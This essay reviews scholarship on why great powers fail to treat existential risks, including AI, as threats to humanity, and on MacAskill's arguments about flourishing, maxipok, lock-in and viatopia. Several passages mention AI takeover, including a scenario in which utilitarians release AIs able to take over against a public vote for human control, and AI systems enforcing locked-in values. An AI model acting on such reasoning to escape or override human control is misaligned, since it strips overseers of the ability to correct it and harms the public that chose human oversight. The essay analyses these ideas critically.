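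The biological weapons talks went better. The United States renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, and three years later the convention banned them altogether. Sears counted this, along with nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter, as a case in which the great powers had agreed on an existential threat. Belfield questions whether it was a success, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sears's own definition of success requires states to reduce the danger, so the convention looks closer to a failure. Such an agreement works only if the great powers can check that each is keeping to it.

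Belfield also mentions the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit anti-ballistic missiles. This example poses a different problem for Sears, because each side gave up most of its defences so that neither would doubt the other's ability to retaliate, which is a calculation about national survival. Leaders can apparently agree to mutual restraint without first making humanity the object they protect.

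Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone judging which account had prevailed among leaders in the 1940s already knows how the talks ended. Sears compared about ten cases, including shorter studies of subjects such as the ozone layer and biodiversity. The ozone case has a rival explanation, since the banned chemicals had affordable substitutes and protecting humanity was unusually cheap. The pattern he found is plausible, but so few cases cannot show how much of it comes from the way leaders frame a danger and how much from the cost of dealing with it.

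Sears found that the great powers had not agreed that AI was an existential threat requiring extraordinary action. According to Deogin, the dissertation describes how states have treated AI mainly as a means to national supremacy. Sears defended the dissertation a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of government had said anything about extinction from AI.

### Is the framing a cause or a symptom?

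Deogin applied the theory to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also wrote the economic model in which wealth eventually makes humanity safer. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win the race to build it. Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to the race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's danger to everyone. Deogin considers the essay dangerous because it presents a race as inevitable and so makes one more likely.

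Stephen Clare replied in the comments that this treats the matter as a choice between stories and leaves out incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that any treaty would be unstable because, if both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, they would also understand that a lag of a few months could become permanent. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would suspect the other of doing so. Deogin answered that states that mainly want security, rather than dominance, might well keep such an agreement. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation, but wanted to compare the dangers on both sides, since attempts at cooperation could also fail or help dangerous technology spread.

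Clare's objection weakens Deogin's essay more than it weakens Sears's theory, which already includes the distribution of power and the interests of the people involved. It also suggests that effort would be best spent on reliable inspection. Speeches about humanity will not reassure leaders who fear that a rival will secretly break an agreement, but inspection might, and those leaders could then choose restraint purely out of national self-interest.

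Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, similarly concludes that existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, and that states will pursue it only if they see it as part of their own national security. They have good reason to see it that way, because the countries that rely on nuclear weapons for protection would be among the first destroyed in a nuclear war. In war games about Taiwan run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three of 15 ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

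This is mostly compatible with Sears's contrast between two competing accounts, though it may seem to conflict with it. Sears objected to policies that treat another state as the threat and military superiority as the answer. A leader can care only about one country and still conclude that it will not survive unless humanity does.

### How a dangerous technology becomes permanent

Lewis-Jones uses ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, to explain why states would keep nuclear weapons even if the weapons endanger them. Nuclear deterrence has become a routine that confirms a country's identity as a nuclear power and defines it against an enemy. Giving up the weapons would threaten that identity, so states prefer the familiar danger of keeping them. Lewis-Jones hopes that liberal states will come to see threatening mass killing as incompatible with their values,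 and that rivals will then move towards "common security", in which each seeks safety with its adversaries rather than against them.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) starts from Sears's work and offers a less psychological explanation. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Many scientists wanted international control of it, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies, alliances and careers depended on the weapons, and they had become hard to get rid of.

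Nuclear weapons also seemed to make major wars rarer but the next one far worse. That can benefit the people in charge while being terrible for humanity. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A leader who serves for eight years benefits from deterrence while facing about an 8% chance of nuclear war. Over a century, the chance is about 63%. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, had already argued that each generation may leave such a threat to the next. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, make the related argument that policymakers tend to "eternalize" nuclear weapons and climate change, treating them as lasting conditions instead of emergencies.

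Rendall's explanation seems the stronger of the two. It does not assume that states have psychological needs, and it can explain why leaders who sincerely fear nuclear war still keep nuclear weapons. Identity may help explain why some countries keep theirs when the strategic benefit is doubtful.

Both of Rendall's conditions could apply to AI. People still disagree about how dangerous it is, while companies, armies and economies are coming to depend on it. Many researchers expect the danger to pass once alignment is solved, which would make AI unlike nuclear weapons. Rendall doubts this, because alignment may be a long, untidy process and may not stay solved. If each new generation of AI brought large benefits and a small chance of disaster, the people in charge could always find it worthwhile to build the next one.

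### Who speaks for humanity?

Even a successful macrosecuritization could go badly. Extraordinary measures free leaders from normal political limits, and on a world scale nobody may be left to restrain them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, value Sears's attempt to bring security theory to existential risk, but they doubt that a logic developed for states can simply be applied to the whole planet. Wæver based the theory on how governments talked about national security, and he partly meant to warn scholars against extending it to poverty or the environment, where it would bring a habit of dividing people into friends and enemies.

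Their first objection is to the word "humanity". People have often used it, and "civilisation" even more, to exclude those they regarded as savages. Treating everyone as one endangered population also hides the fact that a few countries and companies create most of the danger. Sears had acknowledged the problem in 2020, when he told Belfield that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference", and that different communities might fear different threats and want different responses. His framework answers the objection well for extinction, which would affect everyone, but offers much less guidance on who should bear the burden of prevention. A halt to advanced AI, for example, might protect everyone while preserving the lead of the countries that already have it.

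Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, and the emergency ends when the army leaves. A risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm one day, so emergency measures against it have no natural end and can spread into every part of life. Hobson and Corry cite Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considered worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing as protection against technologies that would let small groups devastate civilisation.

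This objection is especially serious for anyone who wants to use Sears's policy framework to reach existential security in Ord's sense. Risk must stay low for as long as humanity exists, so an emergency that lasted until the risk was gone would never end. Sears's framework sets no time limit, but it could add one by reserving extraordinary measures for a definite period, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and leaving the rest to ordinary law. Some evidence suggests that talking about risk need not lead to emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, found that language about threats was used to justify extraordinary measures against specific adversaries, whereas language about risks was associated with prevention through normal regulation.

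The third objection is that a global security elite could present its own interests as those of humanity. Hobson and Corry draw on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when an emergency suspends the normal rules. Sears could reply that his framework relies on mutual restraint, which binds the strongest states too, and that his definition of a great power places most of the responsibility on them. But his theory also lets those states decide when there is an emergency, and they could exempt themselves from the restrictions they place on others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and Sears counted non-proliferation among the successes, yet the treaty let five countries keep their arsenals in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament that they have not fulfilled. An AI agreement written by the United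 States and China could easily make a similar exception for them.

### The two framings in late 2026

Leaders have recently begun to describe AI as a danger to people in general. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's report on the talks that month, no written statement included that agreement.

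On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

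In all these statements, human control is what needs protecting, and the danger is AI itself rather than a foreign country. That fits the first step of macrosecuritization, but the later steps are mostly missing. Nobody has yet shown that the great powers accept AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and the measures in the proposed compact are closer to ordinary regulation than to emergency action. Some of Hobson and Corry's worries would therefore apply only to a much stronger agreement.

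Military planning still centres on national security. An internal Pentagon memo, also dated 30 November, sets out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the American military's drone programmes and begin work by 1 October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December. The command would give more people in government a professional interest in military AI, which is the second of Sears's variables, and might make it harder to agree on human control of weapons. A drone command is not an existential threat, though, and a country could run one while supporting strict limits on superintelligence.

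Britain is not a great power by Sears's definition, so its compact will matter only if the United States and China adopt it. Britain's 1968 proposal for a separate ban on biological weapons likewise became a treaty once the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted it. The treaty had no inspections, which made it easier both to sign and to break. The independent checks in Burnham's proposal could correct that weakness, but the two AI rivals will probably find them the hardest part to accept.

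## MacAskill's case for flourishing and against maxipok

An agreement that kept humans in control of AI for ever would prevent an AI takeover, but people could still use that control to build a mediocre or unjust world. William MacAskill thinks that improving the future humanity gets if it survives may matter as much as making sure that it survives. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

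expected value = surviving × flourishing

Surviving is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

### The size of the two problems

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing, the average value of the future if we survive, is 10% of the best possible. These figures are close to MacAskill's own view. The expected value of the future is then 0.08. Removing all existential risk would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

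Whichever is lower, the chance of survival or the level of flourishing, offers the larger gain. In a reply to readers of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill noted that if flourishing is at 10%, it is the bigger problem as long as existential risk is below 90%, though the argument weakens as the risk rises.

The 10% depends on a very high standard, because MacAskill puts the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He imagines a "common-sense utopia" of happy, free people living at peace, and suggests that the step from today's world to that utopia might be tiny compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. He and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island that a ship is trying to reach. They think the island is small and the crew is unlikely to steer towards it. Someone who thinks the common-sense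 utopia already has most of the value of the best feasible future will put flourishing much higher than 10%. If survival and flourishing were both at 80%, the two problems would be the same size.

The model also leaves out the factor that matters most for existential security. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell derive the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) from three factors: survival this century, survival in later centuries and flourishing. They drop the second factor by assuming that nobody can affect it, but Ord's lasting safeguards are supposed to raise it. If the chance of surviving the later centuries is 50%, perfect flourishing would still add nine times as much value as perfect later survival. If the chance is 1%, which a constant risk of 1% per century would produce after about 460 centuries, perfect later survival would add 11 times as much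 as perfect flourishing. MacAskill's ranking therefore holds only if later risk will be fairly low anyway.

MacAskill and Trammell give another reason to think rescuing humanity is less valuable than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. Average flourishing is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95% likely to be the badly run one, so expected flourishing drops to 1.9% and the rescue is worth only about a fifth as much as it seemed. This argument applies best to last-minute rescues, because institutions that keep risk low for centuries would probably also make the world better run.

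Multiplying the two quantities can justify alarming trades. On the illustrative figures, doubling flourishing to 20% would be worth letting the chance of survival fall from 80% to anything above 40%. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) fears that some people at AI companies would accept such trades. His target is total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and he does not discuss MacAskill's model. But in one relevant scenario, the public votes to keep humans in charge, and utilitarians who regard this as a harmful lock-in release AIs that can take over. MacAskill says that his argument does not require maximising good outcomes by any means, and that special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival. Those limits are not part of the model, so anyone who uses the arithmetic without them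 could accept the trades Hendrycks fears.

### Neglect and tractability

MacAskill also argues that flourishing is more neglected than survival. Most people want to stay alive, so they will probably demand more protection as the dangers become obvious, but hardly anyone feels as strongly about who should own other solar systems. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that, by that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all.

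The same indifference makes progress harder, and MacAskill considers low tractability the strongest argument against his view. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems and rules for space require laws, often international ones, and people may oppose them out of self-interest. Some of the problems will arise only once AI is much more capable, and early work on them may prove irrelevant by then. But work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless when hardly any organisations did it, and MacAskill and Trammell admit they were too sceptical then.

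They estimate that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two roughly cancel out, which would leave flourishing about 100 times more valuable to work on, but they conclude only that it is at least in the same range of priority. That caution is sensible because their plausible values for scale run from 1.9 to 9,801. Combined with the ranges for neglectedness and tractability, this means flourishing could be anywhere from about 0.2 to about 100,000 times as valuable to work on as survival.

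Work on the character of AI systems is possible now. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that this character deserves attention because people will hand more and more decisions to AI. An AI could help its users reflect on their values or simply tell them what they want to hear. Its character could also affect whether it helps somebody seize power, and what it would do with the world if it took over itself. He concedes that an AI with no goals of its own might be safer, since it would have no reason to seek power. But he suspects that an AI trained on human writing would pick up goals anyway, so it may be better to choose good ones, though he regards this as an open empirical question.

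### Maxipok and the strong world government

Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They compare each action with a baseline in which somebody simply wastes the time or money. Let P₀ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. Let P₁ and K₁ be the same quantities after the action. The action then changes expected value by

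(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if we survive. The paper defines maxipok precisely as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is close to the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact.

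Owen Cotton-Barratt objects in his forum comments (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*) that Bostrom offered maxipok as a heuristic, and a heuristic cannot be false. He would judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. Before giving it up, he would want practical guidance that does better, and a proof that better actions sometimes exist does not provide that. This objection is fair to the modest version of maxipok. But Bostrom had also written that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a certain kind of utilitarian, and many longtermists have treated the rule as close to absolute.

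MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which following maxipok does harm. In the example, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero (an existential impact of +0.01). But it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at all times (a trajectory impact of −0.05). If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 1, creating the government lowers the future's expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Under maxipok, creating it is still the right choice because it reduces extinction risk.

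The example covers only one century of risk. If terrorists could still make the weapons a century later, the danger would recur. Suppose that the government would always remove the risk and that nearly all the value of the future comes after the dangerous period:

| Risk without the government | Value without it | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for 1 century | 0.990 | 0.95 |
| 1% a century for 5 centuries | 0.951 | 0.95 |
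| 1% a century for 6 centuries | 0.941 | 0.95 |
| 1% a century for 100 centuries | 0.366 | 0.95 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| 1%, falling by a fifth each century | 0.951 | 0.95 |

From the sixth century on, the government is the better choice. It is better even against a risk that falls by a tenth each century, the rate in Ord's illustration. Refusing the government makes sense only if the danger would pass quickly without it, which requires something like the time of perils hypothesis. The example still shows that maxipok can lead to the wrong choice, because following it means choosing the government in every row.

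The 5% loss is also an assumption. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that competition could push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent this. A world government might therefore improve the future as well as protect it, or it might do far more than 5% damage if it became the kind of power that Hobson and Corry fear. A government that had to be renewed every century would be safer than a permanent one, provided people could really refuse to renew it. MacAskill and Assadi propose similar renewal clauses for major treaties.

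### Are futures either excellent or worthless?

Maxipok would be a reliable guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or extremely good, and if no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it were true, only moving the future from the bad group to the good one would matter much. They consider three ways to defend the assumption.

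Bostrom has suggested that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually develop into an excellent one. As people get richer, they run out of selfish uses for their money, so even a weak wish to do good could end up directing most of the world's resources. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no such limit. Somebody might want to live as long as possible or own as many galaxies as possible. People might also spend their wealth on mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to a god. An immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. People who sincerely want to do whatever is right might still converge as they share evidence, but not everyone with power will want to do what is right.

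Dichotomy could also be true if value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. The common-sense utopia makes this intuitive, since few people would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. The limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but far above the value of today's world. Suffering seems to have no matching limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If a paradise in one of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach is nearly as good as anything can be, while a hell gets worse with every system it fills, then even a tiny chance of a universal hell outweighs all the possible good. Someone who holds this view might conclude that human survival is bad on balance, which would not support maxipok.

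The third defence is that the best way of using matter and energy may be more than a thousand times better than almost every other likely way. If so, a civilisation would either find that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. Some human experience supports this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived sensations usually grow much more slowly than the stimuli causing them, and few people would swap ten years of their best experiences for three days of perfect bliss followed by ten neutral years. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which is reasonable, since human pleasures are poor evidence about the best use of matter and energy.

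Their strongest reply holds even if the third defence is right. Different groups may divide space between them, and only some will use their share well. If the groups that use it well hold 30% of the resources, the future gets roughly 30% of its possible value, and raising their share to 31% would improve it without preventing any catastrophe. If thousands of groups shared space, however, their differences would tend to average out, and the total value would be harder to change.

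They also argue that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because averaging a two-cluster distribution with a more even one puts some probability in the middle. This argument fails if the stakes are much higher in the two-cluster case, because that case would then dominate the average. They reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to a view on which the best use is 100,000 times better than the rest, then more still to one on which it is ten billion times better, and so on without end.

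### Lock-in this century

Maxipok could still be right if everything short of an existential catastrophe eventually fades, as most empires and ideologies have. Lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent, would prevent that fading. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, and they describe two ways it could happen.

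Artificial general intelligence could enforce a law or constitution indefinitely, since exact copies and backups could keep its goals from changing. A dictator who expected to hold power for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have the AI needed to rule forever.

Space settlement could make the division of resources permanent. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. They are light years apart, so attackers would struggle to hit precise targets, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever reached a system first could then keep it and preserve their values and form of government there.

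An AI with fixed values would still learn new things, and what it learned could change how it pursues its values or even what it understands them to mean, so a lock-in might not be completely permanent. But this doubt applies equally to the hope that aligned AI will protect humanity for billions of years, since both depend on an AI staying the same. Anyone who expects AI to keep existential risk low for that long should also expect that it could preserve a bad constitution.

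Cotton-Barratt accepts that lock-in matters but thinks existential risk already covers most of it. He suspects that most lock-ins that would predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such a future would count as an existential catastrophe, so preventing it is already part of following maxipok. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

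Much of this disagreement comes from how each side classifies futures. In the full version of MacAskill's model, a future counts as survival unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. MacAskill would therefore class a future locked in at 5% of the best feasible value as survival with poor flourishing, while Cotton-Barratt would class it as an existential catastrophe. Both would want to prevent it. In practice, they disagree about smaller losses, like the 5% loss in the world government example, and about how often such losses occur.

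Maxipok also has a political advantage. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that could end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. They might instead race to lock in their own values. MacAskill and Assadi's proposals for delay suffer less from this problem. Rivals could agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space without agreeing on who should eventually own them.

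### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a goal for the transition to superintelligence that does not depend on knowing what the best future is. A society in viatopia is on course for a near-best future but has not yet reached one. He compares aiming for viatopia to educating a teenager who has not chosen a career and will benefit from keeping options open. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal that later generations usually find appalling, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which helps little when many huge problems arrive together.

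MacAskill now treats the long reflection, which he and Ord had earlier promoted, as one possible form of viatopia:

| | Existential security (Ord) | Long reflection | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect humanity's potential | Decide how to use it | Be able to steer towards a near-best future |
| Existential risk | Low, and stays low | Low for as long as the reflection lasts | Very low |
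| Moral reflection | Not required | The main task | People are able and willing to do it, and better arguments tend to win |
| Irreversible choices | Must not destroy humanity's potential | Major ones wait | Many futures stay open |
| Wealth and knowledge | Only as needed for safety | Not specified | Abundant |
| Cooperation | As needed for safety | Enough to hold the debate and prevent rash action | Avoids war and allows gains from trade |
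| Duration | The whole future | Until people reach lasting conclusions | Until society reaches a near-best future |

MacAskill offers the entries for viatopia as provisional illustrations. They draw on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things a rational person wants whatever else they want. For individuals, these include health and freedom of thought, and MacAskill looks for equivalents for a whole society.

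A society could have existential security without being a viatopia, because Ord does not count gradual failures as existential catastrophes. It is less clear whether a society could be a viatopia without existential security, because it could be on track for a near-best future while still facing unresolved dangers. MacAskill's list includes very low catastrophic risk, but Ord's definition explicitly requires the risk to stay low.

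Cotton-Barratt had earlier proposed a similar target in *Beyond Maxipok*. He argued that avoiding existential risk is necessary for a great future but not sufficient, because people would almost certainly also need a good process of reflection to guide them there. He wanted to complement maxipok, not replace it, and warned against committing to a particular process before anyone understands what a good one requires. The follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, gives higher priority to AI systems that help people cooperate and become wiser. These systems would also help with existential security, so the two goals overlap considerably in practice.

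Viatopia is harder to recognise than existential security. Nobody can measure existential risk precisely, but people can check whether a treaty has inspections or a laboratory has safeguards. To know that a society is on track for a near-best future, they would need some idea of what that future would look like. Two of the conditions MacAskill lists also conflict. He wants many futures to stay open, but he also wants the arrangements that keep them open to be hard to overturn. A constitution enforced by AI could provide that stability, but if it wrongly excluded some group from the debate, such as conscious AI systems, it could also prevent later generations from correcting the mistake.
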